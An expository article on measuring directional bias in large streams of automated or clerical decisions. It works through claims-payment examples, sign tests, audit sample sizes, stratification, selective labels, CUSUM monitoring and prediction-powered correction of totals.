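# Measuring Directional Bias in High-Volume Decisions That Pass Accuracy Checks

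## What a directional lean is and why accuracy checks miss it

Directional bias is the tendency of errors in a stream of decisions to fall more on one side than the other. It matters most where an organisation makes very large numbers of small, similar decisions, such as which billing code fits a hospital visit, whether a tax return needs further review, how much to lend against a house, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. A language model, an older statistical program or clerks working from a manual may make these decisions. Each decision has little effect alone, but budgets, tax receipts and published statistics are sums of such decisions. A sum depends on which way the errors fall as well as how many there are, but most quality checks only count the errors.

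Suppose two systems each process 1,000,000 payment claims and get 4% of them wrong, always by $50. Both are 96% accurate. System A overpays 2% of claims and underpays another 2%, so its errors come to $1 million in each direction and cancel. System B overpays 3.5% and underpays 0.5%. Its overpayments total $1.75 million and its underpayments $250,000, so whoever funds the claims loses a net $1.5 million, even though a reviewer checking B's errors one at a time would find none larger than $50.

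The signed error of a decision is the system's decision minus the reference answer, which is the answer an audit treats as correct, usually from an expert reviewer or a later outcome. The lean is the average signed error over a stated population of decisions. It is zero for system A and +$1.50 per claim for system B. Gross error is the sum of all errors with the signs dropped, and it is $2 million for both systems. Official improper-payment rates count errors this way. Net error is the total of the errors in one direction minus the total in the other, which is zero for A and $1.5 million for B.

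### How lean and noise grow with volume

A's total will not be exactly zero. The signed error on any one claim is b + u, where b is the lean and u is noise that averages zero. Over N claims, the total error is N × b plus the sum of the N noise terms. If the noise terms are independent, their variances add, so their sum has a standard deviation of σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation for one claim. For A, 4% of claims have a squared error of 2,500, so the variance is 100 and σ is $10. Over a million claims, chance alone gives A's total a standard deviation of about $10,000.

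B's noise is almost the same size, with a σ of $9.89 per claim, but its total lean grows in proportion to N. Over 100 claims, B overpays by $150 on average, with noise of about $99, so a supervisor could reasonably attribute the excess to luck. Over 10,000 claims, the figures are $15,000 and $989. Over a million, they are $1.5 million and $9,887, making the lean about 150 times the noise. As the number of claims grows, A's average error approaches zero, while B's approaches an overpayment of $1.50 per claim.

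*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with solar panels. A classifier of satellite images correctly recognises 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of those without. In a town of 1,000 houses where 100 have panels, it will count 125, made up of 98 real ones and 27 false ones (3% of the other 900). In a city of 10,000 houses where 1,000 have panels, it will count 1,250. As long as 10% of roofs have panels, the overcount stays at 25% however many roofs are classified.

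The square-root rule assumes that errors are independent, which is less likely when a single model decides every case. A thousand clerks have different habits, some of which offset others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of correlated errors in AI forecasting, discusses Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument that when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them and the benefit of having many deciders disappears. Even a correlation of 0.001 between the errors on any two of A's claims would raise the standard deviation of A's total from $10,000 to about $316,000. Noise then becomes harder to distinguish from a lean, because a misreading that one model repeats on every claim of a certain type acts as a lean for as long as such claims keep arriving.

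Random disturbance in the inputs does not guarantee balanced errors in the outputs either. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added typos, informal spelling and collapsed punctuation to texts that four language models were judging for bias. These changes favoured neither verdict, yet with results pooled over the four judges, neutral texts that came out as biased outnumbered biased texts that came out as neutral in all 25 noise conditions. The paper allows for a more charitable reading, that the typos brought out bias the judges had first overlooked, but even on that reading the judgments moved mostly one way.

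### Checks that drop the sign

The usual measures of quality give the two claims systems identical marks.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Mean absolute error per claim | $2 | $2 |
| Root mean squared error per claim | $10 | $10 |
| Claims within a $50 tolerance | 100% | 100% |
| Gross error | $2 million | $2 million |
| Lean per claim | $0 | +$1.50 |
| Net error | $0 | $1.5 million |

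The squared-error row is the same for A and B even though mean squared error includes the lean. It equals the lean squared plus the variance of the noise, which is 0 + 100 for A and 2.25 + 97.75 for B. B's lean adds only a small term, and its slightly smaller variance exactly offsets it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which measures how far language models' ratings stray from an outside benchmark, faces the same difficulty. Its main squared-error model discards whether a language model rates too high or too low, so the paper fits further models that restore the sign to each squared error.

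For yes/no decisions, many developers report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positive cases the system finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose a test set has 100 positive cases. A classifier with 20 false alarms and 20 misses has an F1 of 0.80 and marks 100 cases positive, the correct number. A classifier with 35 false alarms and 10 misses has the same F1 but marks 125 cases positive, and one with 5 false alarms and 30 misses also has the same F1 but marks 75.

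Real systems show the pattern too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model as the labeller to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The paper compares several models with a single review by a trained non-expert. In one policy area, GPT-5 with a baseline prompt and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same F1, at 8.5 and 8.8 points below the reviewer's. But GPT-5's false-alarm rate was 4.5 points above the reviewer's, while Claude's was 2.7 points below it, and Claude missed 14 points more of the true violations. The two models would therefore produce quite different counts of violations, which comparing them on F1 alone would not reveal.

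The more accurate of two systems can therefore give a worse total. Esuli and Sebastiani, who study how to estimate how common a class is (a task they call quantification), make this point about classifiers in general. In the claims example, a system that got 10% of claims wrong, half too high and half too low, would be only 90% accurate, but its total would typically fall within about $16,000 of the truth, while B's total misses by $1.5 million.

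Agreement with human reviewers also misses a lean, because an agreement rate is accuracy measured with the reviewer's answer as the reference. Correlation may be even worse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) simulates the relationship between students' performance and a score for how specific their goals are. When every goal score is one unit too high, the estimated slope is 0.49, the same as with no error and close to the true value of 0.50. When the scores contain random error instead, the slope drops to 0.29. A check based on correlation would therefore flag random error but miss a lean, even though random error mostly cancels out in a total while a lean remains.

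Taking a majority vote among several labellers helps only with errors they do not share. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) explains that in data mined from scientific papers, independent sources outvote a random slip, but a misread unit convention repeats from paper to paper and can outnumber the correct values. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) expresses the problem formally. When researchers use machine labels in a later analysis, the resulting bias is the average, across cases, of the signed label error multiplied by how much the label matters to that analysis. Neither high accuracy nor pooling several imperfect labels into one makes that average zero.

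Accuracy figures can also leave out awkward cases. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studies language models that infer people's demographic group from their names, notes that the models refuse some names and that benchmarks then compute accuracy on the rest. Refusals unrelated to the outcome under study only shrink the sample, but refusals related to it bias estimates from the remaining names, and no accuracy figure for those names could reveal that bias.

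Checks that set a tolerance for each case can also miss a lean. A rule that reopens a claim only when it is off by more than $50 would pass every claim that either system handles. Regulators of scales and fuel pumps have long known about this gap. Under NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026), the American standard for commercial weighing and measuring devices, each device has a tolerance, but a business is not maintaining its equipment properly if its devices "predominantly" err in its favour. Anyone who adjusts a device must bring its error as close to zero as practicable, so a business may not set every pump just inside the favourable edge of the tolerance. An Illinois rule, *Maintenance of Equipment* (2008), defines "predominantly" numerically, and a filling station can fail its test even when every pump is within tolerance. A business fails if most of its devices err in its favour and the average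 error in its favour exceeds half the tolerance, or if the average for any single product or grade does.

### Yes/no decisions and the point where the sign flips

Where a decision has only two answers, the lean follows from three quantities. Let p be the prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive in the population being judged. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of true negatives that the system marks positive, and m the miss rate, the share of true positives that it marks negative. A false alarm has a signed error of +1, a miss has −1 and a correct decision has 0. Only negative cases can produce false alarms, so false alarms make up (1 − p) × f of all decisions, and misses make up p × m. Therefore:

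net lean = (1 − p) × f − p × m = f − p × (f + m)

The lean falls linearly as prevalence rises and crosses zero at p = f / (f + m). The system counts too many positives below that prevalence and too few above it. Kloos and colleagues point out that an imperfect classifier with fixed error rates counts correctly at exactly one prevalence. For their solar-panel classifier it is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60% of roofs, a level few towns reach.

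*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same flip in the direction of error for language models that mark other models' answers right or wrong. In its example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones scores a model too high if the model's true accuracy is below 75% and too low if it is above. A model that is right 50% of the time would get an expected score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would get 84%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

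When prevalence is very low, false alarms outnumber missed violations, so the measured prevalence is too high. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, one view in a thousand goes to violating content, and the labeller catches 90% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The labeller is right on about 99.9% of cases, but the measured prevalence is 90% too high because false alarms from the harmless majority are about as numerous as the real violations. With the same error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a prevalence of roughly 1%, and above that the platform would understate the prevalence of violations.

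Under this formula, a system's lean depends partly on the claims it handles, so the definition of lean has to name a population. If System A decides whether each claim merits a $50 supplement, and half of all claims do, then its false-alarm rate and miss rate are both 4% and its errors balance. If the same system, with the same error rates, is used in a region where only 10% of claims merit the supplement, its accuracy is still 96%, but its lean is 0.036 − 0.004, or +3.2 percentage points. It then overpays by $1.6 million per million claims, more than B did at the start.

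All this assumes that f and m stay constant as p changes, but they may not. Dobi and colleagues warn that widely seen or risky posts can be harder to judge than the average post. If they are, error rates from a convenient test set misstate the rates for the posts users actually saw.

### Overall lean and lean between groups

A system with no overall lean can still be consistently unfair to groups within the total. Suppose System A's million claims are split into two groups of 500,000. In the first, 2.5% of claims are too high and 1.5% too low, a lean of +1%. In the second, 1.5% are too high and 2.5% too low, a lean of −1%. Across both groups, 2% are too high and 2% too low, which matches the original description of System A. The first group collects about $250,000 too much and the second about $250,000 too little, while chance would move either total by only about $7,000. Comparing accuracy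 across the groups would not reveal the difference, because accuracy is 96% in both.

The lean between groups is the difference between their leans, here two percentage points or $1 per claim. It can be large even when the overall lean is zero. If B errs in the same proportions for everyone, it overpays all groups alike, and the lean between groups is zero however large the overall lean is.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal leans. Suppose A, with its 4% false alarms and 4% misses, handles claims from two groups, and 10% of claims in the first group and 90% in the second merit the supplement. The formula gives leans of +3.2 and −3.2 points. Accuracy, false-alarm rate and miss rate are identical across the groups, yet a claim in the first group brings in on average $3.20 more, relative to what it merits, than a claim in the second. With errors of this kind, one also cannot assume that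 a measured gap between groups is too small. *Who Gets Counted?* notes that when researchers use a machine to assign each person to a single group and then compare the groups, mistakes in the assignment can push the gap in either direction.

### When a lean is intended

A lean is sometimes the right policy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that false positives and false negatives both count towards accuracy but may have different implications for the quality of decisions. When they do, the best system will usually err towards the less harmful side. A and B make the same number of errors of the same size. If a $50 underpayment to a sick claimant is even slightly worse than a $50 overpayment, B is the better system, and the $1.5 million is what it costs to spare 15,000 people an underpayment.

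The same logic sets the threshold in yes/no decisions. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, expected harm is lowest when the system flags every case with more than a one-in-ten chance of being positive. Given 1,000 cases that each have a 20% chance, the system should flag them all, even though only about 200 are positive. Using the 1,000 flags to estimate how common the problem is would therefore overstate it. Pinterest separates measurement from decisions about individual cases, so its measurement labels trigger no action against any post or user.

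Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, use a loaded die to show that the same lean can be improper in one setting and proper in another. A gambler who secretly uses one is cheating, but students may properly build an identical die if their teacher has offered better grades for rolling sixes by any method. Legal document review software likewise leans towards finding relevant documents, as its users want. The article also describes an unintended lean in junior lawyers. When given batches with almost no relevant documents, they consistently mark some documents as relevant anyway, because finding none feels like failing at the job.

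Developers often introduce a lean without noticing when they tune a classifier for F1. According to *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the classifier with the best possible F1 also minimises expected cost when the two kinds of error are given certain unequal costs. If the best achievable F1 is 0.80, the implied cost is 0.60 for a miss and 0.40 for a false alarm. If it is 0.50, the costs are 0.75 and 0.25. Tuning for F1 therefore favours flagging, and does so more strongly on harder tasks. The weighting also shifts with prevalence, a fault that *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) finds in F-scores in general. That paper suggests using expected cost instead, with the costs written down and the prevalence set to the level expected in use.

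An operator has to write down what lean it will accept before measuring the actual one. If it explains that underpayments are worse only after seeing a lean of +3%, it could use the same explanation to justify any other positive lean the audit found. The statement needs to specify a population, a sign convention and a number, which can be zero. If B's operator had declared in advance that it would accept a lean of +1% to protect claimants, an audit could have attributed $500,000 of the $1.5 million to policy and $1 million to error.

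## How many audited decisions it takes to detect a lean

Nobody can review a million claims by hand, so an operator has to estimate the lean from a sample. The simplest trustworthy sample is a random audit, in which each decision is drawn with a known probability that doesn't depend on what the system or its operator suspects about it. A reviewer supplies the reference answer for each sampled decision, and the auditor records the signed error. At 96% accuracy, an audit of 400 claims yields about 384 zeros and 16 errors, and only those 16 errors provide evidence about direction.

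### The sign test and the confidence interval

The sign test checks whether upward and downward errors are equally common. The auditor sets the correct decisions aside and counts the errors in each direction. If the two directions are equally common, the number of upward errors behaves like the number of heads when a fair coin is tossed once for each error. System B from the claims example overpays 3.5% of claims and underpays 0.5%, so a typical audit of 400 claims finds 14 overpayments and 2 underpayments. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 137 contain 14 or more heads, which is 0.2%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.4%, well under the usual 5% limit. McNemar's test applies the same arithmetic to paired inputs.

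This test can't detect a lean from fewer than six errors, since even five errors out of five on one side have a p-value of 6.25%. At a 4% error rate, finding six errors requires auditing about 150 claims. The test also ignores the size of each error, so it can establish the direction of a lean but not how large it is.

A confidence interval for the mean signed error gives a range for the size of the lean. Each overpayment scores +1, each underpayment −1 and each correct claim 0. The mean in the audit above is 12/400, or 3 percentage points. The variance of the scores is the error rate minus the square of the lean, here 0.04 − 0.0009 = 0.0391, so the standard error is √(0.0391/400), or 0.99 points. The 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. At $50 an error, that is a net overpayment of between $530,000 and $2.5 million per million claims. An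 audit of 400 claims is therefore enough to establish the direction of the lean here, but the upper estimate of its size is more than four times the lower one.

### The sample-size formula

Before starting, an auditor needs to know how many cases will give a real lean a good chance of showing up. Let the true lean be b and the standard deviation of a single signed error σ. The estimate from n cases then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the auditor declares a lean when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. For 80% power, that point must lie at or beyond the 1.96 limit:

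b − 0.84 σ/√n ≥ 1.96 σ/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / b² = 7.84 × variance / lean²

For System B this is 7.84 × 0.0391 / 0.0009, or about 340 claims. The formula relies on a normal approximation. The exact sign test is conservative with so few errors and has about 77% power at that sample size. The table keeps the error rate at 4% and changes only how the errors are split between the two directions.

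| Lean (percentage points) | Errors up / down | Audited cases for 80% power | Net error per million $50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5% / 0.5% | 340 | $1.5 million |
| 2 | 3% / 1% | 780 | $1 million |
| 1 | 2.5% / 1.5% | 3,100 | $500,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.25% / 1.75% | 12,500 | $250,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.05% / 1.95% | 314,000 | $50,000 |

Detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many audited cases. Certifying accuracy takes far fewer. About 370 cases are enough to estimate an accuracy of 96% to within ±2 points, and about 1,475 are enough for ±1 point. The same cases measure the lean about as precisely, because the variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.0384 and that of a signed error is about 0.04. But a one-point margin, though small relative to 96, is twice the size of a half-point lean, so an audit of 1,475 cases has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a lean that small.

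An audit that finds no significant lean may therefore have been too small to detect one. Hai and Li (2026) make this point in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* about simple classifiers that look for demographic information in a language model's internal activations. In their example, a classifier separates the groups perfectly when every sentence names a gender. It scores 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on a hundred sentences that mostly don't name one. The smallest signal such a test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. When the signal may be below that threshold, Hai and Li want the auditor to report "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". An auditor of claims can do the equivalent by publishing the interval around the measured lean. If 1,475 cases show a lean of zero plus or minus one point, the million claims could still carry a net error of $500,000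 in either direction.

### Strata, weights and large amounts

A simple random sample spends most of its cases where errors are rare or small. A stratified audit first divides the decisions into groups, or strata, then draws at random within each and combines the results by size:

estimated lean = sum over strata of (N_s / N) × (mean signed error in stratum s)

Here N_s is the number of decisions in stratum s, and N is the total. For a fixed number of audited cases, the sampling error is smallest when each stratum's share of the audit is proportional to N_s × S_s, where S_s is the standard deviation of the stratum's signed errors. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Suppose 900,000 claims are routine, with a standard deviation of $5, and 100,000 are complex, with a standard deviation of $30. The products are 4.5 million and 3 million, so an audit of 1,000 claims should include 600 routine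 and 400 complex ones. Its standard error is $0.24 per claim. With 900 routine and 100 complex claims, in proportion to stratum size, the standard error would be $0.34, and reducing it to $0.24 would require auditing 2,000 claims.

Each audited routine claim now represents 1,500 claims, and each complex one represents 250. These numbers are inverse-probability weights, which equal one divided by the chance that the audit would select that claim. Leaving them out can reverse the sign of the estimated lean. If routine claims lean by +$1 and complex ones by −$5, the overall lean is +$0.40, but the unweighted average of the 1,000 audited errors is −$1.40. A sign test on the raw counts fails for the same reason, so the auditor has to test the weighted mean.

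The strata should include cases on which the system took no action. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Compared with the employers' own entries, the model made about 300 false alarms and 2,600 misses. It labelled 6.9% of postings remote when the true share was 13.4%, a lean of −6.5 points. The usual check is to read a sample of the postings labelled remote, and about 95% of those were correct judging by their text. This check can find false alarms but not misses, so the model would have passed despite missing 55% of remote jobs.

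By the formula above, a simple random sample of about 145 postings would have been enough to detect a lean this large. Locating it takes a larger sample, because Farahat's analysis compares postings within ten groups, and 250 random postings would contain only about 18 misses across all of them. The design therefore splits each group into flagged and unflagged postings and samples all 20 strata. A pilot of 150 to 300 postings estimates the spread in each stratum, and a second wave follows Neyman allocation. If the pilot finds no errors in a stratum, the estimated spread is zero and Neyman allocation would assign it no more postings. But zero errors in n postings shows only that the error rate is probably below 3/n, which is 5% for a pilot of 60. Farahat uses that upper bound so that the second wave still includes these strata. Even so, each sampled posting in the largest unflagged stratum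 could represent about 300 postings, so one reviewer mistake there could change the estimated number of misses by about 300.

Real payment errors are not all $50, and a few large ones can increase the sample an audit needs. Suppose 1% of System B's claims are large enough that an error on one comes to $5,000, while the error rates stay the same for claims of every size. The lean doubles to about $2.99 per claim, but the standard deviation rises from about $10 to $100, so the required random sample grows from 340 claims to about 8,900. An auditor who drew only 340 would have an 87% chance of finding no large error. The estimate would then be near $1.50, half the true lean, and its interval would be deceptively narrow.

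Stratifying by claim size removes most of the problem. In this example, N_s × S_s is nearly equal for small and large claims, so half the audit should come from the 1% of claims that are large. The required total then falls back to about 340. That figure is a minimum, because each half would contain only about seven errors and the normal approximation is rough with so few.

A system can also lean upward by number of decisions but downward by dollar value, if it makes many small errors upward and a few large ones downward. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, reports the risk of automatically approving or blocking transactions both by count and by value, capping values at the 99th percentile to compare datasets. Capping makes an estimate more stable, but the estimate then no longer measures the full amounts that affect a budget.

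### Errors with a shared cause

The formula treats every audited case as separate evidence. Auditors often draw cases in batches, such as 20 claims from each of 50 hospitals, and one misapplied coding rule may then affect a whole batch. If cases in the same batch have signed errors with correlation ρ, and each batch holds m cases, then

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so 1,000 audited claims carry as much information as about 149 independent ones. Detecting System B's 3-point lean would take about 2,300 claims in such batches. Adding hospitals helps far more than adding claims per hospital, because at that correlation 50 hospitals can never provide more information than about 167 independent claims, no matter how many claims the auditor reads at each.

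Drawing claims individually from the whole million avoids this loss when estimating how far last year's decisions leaned, but it helps less with predicting next year's lean. If most of last year's errors came from three faulty rules, the operator has three examples of faulty rules to predict from, however many claims each rule affected.

Unequal batch sizes further increase the number of decisions needed to detect a lean. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes an effective number of hospitals by squaring the total number of cases and dividing by the sum of the squared hospital counts. If one hospital supplies 500 of 1,000 cases and 50 others supply 10 each, the 51 hospitals count as about 3.9. The audit excludes any group of cases that has fewer than 10 effective hospitals or draws more than 20% of its cases from a single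 hospital.

Treating errors that share a cause as independent produces false findings as well as overconfident estimates. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits the confidence scores of language models that answer each prompt several times. Answers to the same prompt often repeat the same mistake, so a test that counts them separately can reject a score that has no systematic error. The paper therefore averages the errors within each prompt and counts each prompt as one observation.

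### When reviewers see only selected cases

In many systems, the cases that reach a reviewer are not a random sample. Correct answers are known only for cases that somebody chose to check or approve, a problem called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court, so records of missed court dates cover only released defendants. A related problem in medicine, verification bias, has been studied since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only patients selected for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis.

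Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, work out how large the distortion can be when audits follow the system's own scores. Let the system give each case a score F, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reviewers check every case that scores above 0.5 and a fraction π of the others. Suppose first that the scores are perfect, so that the reference answer Y always equals F. The true average of Y is 0.5. The high-scoring half averages 0.75 and the low-scoring half 0.25, so the audited cases average (0.75 + 0.25π) / (1 + π). That exceeds the truth by

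0.25 × (1 − π) / (1 + π)

If reviewers check a tenth of the low scorers, the excess is 0.20, and it approaches 0.25 as the fraction checked, π, approaches zero. If the reference answer falls as the score rises, with Y = 1 − F, the bias has the same size and the opposite sign. The error in the average converges to these values as audits accumulate, so a larger audit of the same kind does not reduce the bias.

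The measured lean depends on how the auditor computes it. If the auditor compares the perfect system's average score over all cases, 0.5, with the reviewers' average over the audited cases, the system appears to score about 0.20 too low. Comparing each score with its reference answer avoids that mistake but fails in the second scenario. There, the signed error F − Y equals 2F − 1, which averages +0.5 among high scorers, −0.5 among low scorers and zero overall. When π is a tenth, the lean measured on the audited cases is +0.41, although the system has none.

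Inverse-probability weights correct both calculations. If each audited low scorer counts ten times and each high scorer once, the lean in the second scenario returns to zero. This works only if the operator recorded the audit probabilities and every kind of case had some chance of being audited, which is why Ao and colleagues set a minimum audit rate for every segment. A very low minimum can still make the estimate noisy. At a rate of 1%, each audited case counts as a hundred, and the worst-case variance in their analysis grows with 1/π², where π is the audit probability.

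Targeted review is still better for finding and correcting individual errors. In tests reported in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. But harm was eleven times as common in the targeted 5% as among all decisions, so the rate found there overstates the overall rate. An operator who wants both to correct errors and to measure the lean can review all the highest-scoring cases and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group by its share of all decisions when estimating the lean.

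### Searching many subgroups

Detecting a 3-point lean between two groups takes about 700 audited cases in each group. The total is about four times the 340 cases needed to detect an overall lean of that size, because the audit has to cover both groups and the difference contains the noise of both. Testing many groups also makes false findings more likely, and an auditor who runs 41 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no leans has an 88% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 41, keeps that chance to at most 5%, but it raises the number of cases needed to detect a 3-point lean within one group from 340 to about 720. Auditing 41 separate groups would then take nearly 30,000 cases.

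The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less severe correction. It ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than q × rank / L, and reports that finding and all those ranked before it. Under suitable conditions, the expected share of false findings among those reported stays below q. Auditors can also search for patterns in one half of the audit and check them in the other. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example. Among 34 properties of test questions, one was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the first half of the data, with a p-value of 0.8%. The Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment raised the p-value to 28%, and in the second half the difference was only 5 points.

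These safeguards leave small audits with very little power to detect a lean. Repantis and colleagues ran simulations modelled on their own audits of 115 to 160 questions, split about evenly between searching for patterns and checking them. They planted one real pattern, in which errors occurred 40% of the time without a certain property and 45%, 50% or 55% of the time with it. Their procedure confirmed the 5-point difference in at most 1% of runs, the 10-point difference in 1.5% to 3.7%, and the 15-point difference in 3.8% to 9.7%. To be confirmed in 80% of runs, the difference had to be 36 or 37 points in two of the audits, and 46 or 47 in the smallest, which also tested the most properties.

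The procedure is weak partly because it requires the difference to reach 10 points in the second half of the questions. Its planning formula implies that a true 15-point difference needs about 276 questions in that half for an 80% chance of meeting this requirement, and there were only 60 to 80. A true difference of exactly 10 points would meet it only about half the time at any sample size. The procedure also compares error rates, so an auditor looking for leans has to replace the error count with the signed error.

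When subgroups lean in opposite directions, a test of the overall figure can miss the leans at any sample size. Dey and colleagues simulated two equally common subgroups in which the true chance of a correct answer was 5 points above the system's confidence score for one and 5 points below it for the other. A test using only the scores rejected calibration in about 5% of runs, the same rate as for a perfectly calibrated system. A test that also used the subgroup rejected it in 13% of runs with 100 prompts, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. When the error was instead a distortion of the score common to everyone, adding the subgroup to the test lowered the detection rate at 500 prompts from 68% to 56%.

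That simulation supplied the right subgroups in advance. Modenesi and colleagues instead learn them from one set of data, by grouping cases whose features predict the outcome in similar ways, and then measure signed errors in a separate set. They tried this on synthetic data based on a real algorithm that chooses patients for extra care. The overall error was undetectable, but the predictions understated illness for a third of the patient records and overstated it for the rest. The method lists groups with fewer than 100 cases as untested. For the others, it reports how large an error the data can rule out, so that readers don't mistake a failure to detect error for proof of balance.

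### Watching for a lean over time

A model update or a new billing code can introduce a lean into a system that was balanced when the auditor last looked. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such changes by adding up small deviations that mean little individually. Suppose an auditor checks 100 random claims each week and records the net error x in percentage points. For a balanced system with a 4% error rate, x has a standard deviation of 2. The chart for upward leans starts at zero and updates each week by the rule

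S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − 1)

and it signals when S passes 10. The 1 is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero while the errors balance. If eight weeks bring net errors of 3, −1, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3, the sum runs 2, 0, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11 and signals in the eighth week, though no single week was outside the usual 95% range of about ±4. A second chart with the signs reversed watches for downward leans. If weekly figures are roughly normal, the pair gives a false alarm about once in nine years and detects a new 3-point lean after about six weeks on average.

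Running an ordinary 5% test every week would be much less reliable. If each week's data is tested separately, a balanced system has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting all the data collected so far also raises the risk, to about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty. An auditor who stops as soon as a result turns significant will therefore find leans that do not exist.

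One solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false result among the looks in advance. Deng gives the look at time t a share proportional to 1/t², which keeps the total within the limit however long monitoring lasts. With one quantity to test, the first look has a threshold of 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. Deng also divides the allowance among the score cut-offs, since trying several adds chances of a false result, as extra looks do.

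An auditor can also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with 95% probability, which allows the auditor to stop at any time. In the version that Ao and colleagues use, the interval after 10,000 audited decisions is a little over twice as wide as a fixed-sample interval based on the same variance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to test whether performance falls below a set level in any subgroup above a minimum size. The test can show that such a subgroup exists without identifying it.

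A strict rule can remove nearly all of an audit's power. *CleanScore* (2026) planted a ten-point advantage in simulated audits of benchmark scores. With 200 audited items, an ordinary interval detected the advantage in 96% of audits on one benchmark and 100% on another, while the paper's stricter rule for making a public claim detected it in 5% and 11%. The multiplier of 7.84 applies to a single look at the data at the 5% level, so the auditor has to choose the monitoring rule before calculating the sample size.

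Reference answers also arrive late, especially when they depend on an appeal, a default or a disputed charge. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate from past labels without an assumption about how fast the rate can change. The same past records are compatible with today's automated decisions being all correct or all wrong. In Deng's method, the organisation states a maximum rate of change in advance, multiplies it by the average age of the audit evidence and adds the result to the estimated risk. Applied to a lean, a maximum rate of 0.2 points a month and evidence five months old would raise an upper limit of 1 point to 2. More frequent audits would reduce the amount added by supplying fresher evidence, but they need the same reviewers who handle the cases the system cannot decide.

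## Estimating a lean when reference answers are few or faulty

An audit of a few hundred claims can show which way a system leans, but budgeting requires a corrected total, and reviewers can't check enough claims to calculate one from their answers alone. Statisticians therefore combine the reviewers' reference answers, which cover only a few claims, with the system's decisions, which cover every claim but may lean. Errors in the reference answers, including any lean by the reviewers, carry over into the corrected total.

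### Adding the audit's correction to the system's total

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted answers. For an average, the calculation is

estimated true average = average decision over all cases + average of (reference answer − decision) over a random checked subset

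The second term averages the errors with their signs reversed, so it equals the negative of the lean. The paper writes the same formula as a subtraction of the lean, which it calls the rectifier.

Suppose System B from the claims example pays $200 per claim on average, with a standard deviation of $150 between claims. Reviewers check 400 random claims and find a mean correction of −$1.50, with a standard deviation of $10. The corrected average is $198.50. Its standard error is $10/√400, or $0.50, so the 95% interval is ±$0.98 per claim. Over a million claims, B paid $200 million, and the correct total is about $198.5 million, give or take $980,000. If the auditor had averaged the reviewers' 400 answers instead, the interval would have been ±$14.70 per claim, because claims vary far more than B's errors do.

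The paper's full interval is ±1.96 × √(σ_e²/n + σ_f²/N), where σ_e is the standard deviation of the signed errors in the n checked cases and σ_f is the standard deviation of the decisions in all N cases. The σ_f term matters when the N cases are a sample from a larger population, such as all the claims that might arrive in a typical year. It is unnecessary when the question is only about the N cases. With a million claims, it widens the margin only from $0.98 to $1.02.

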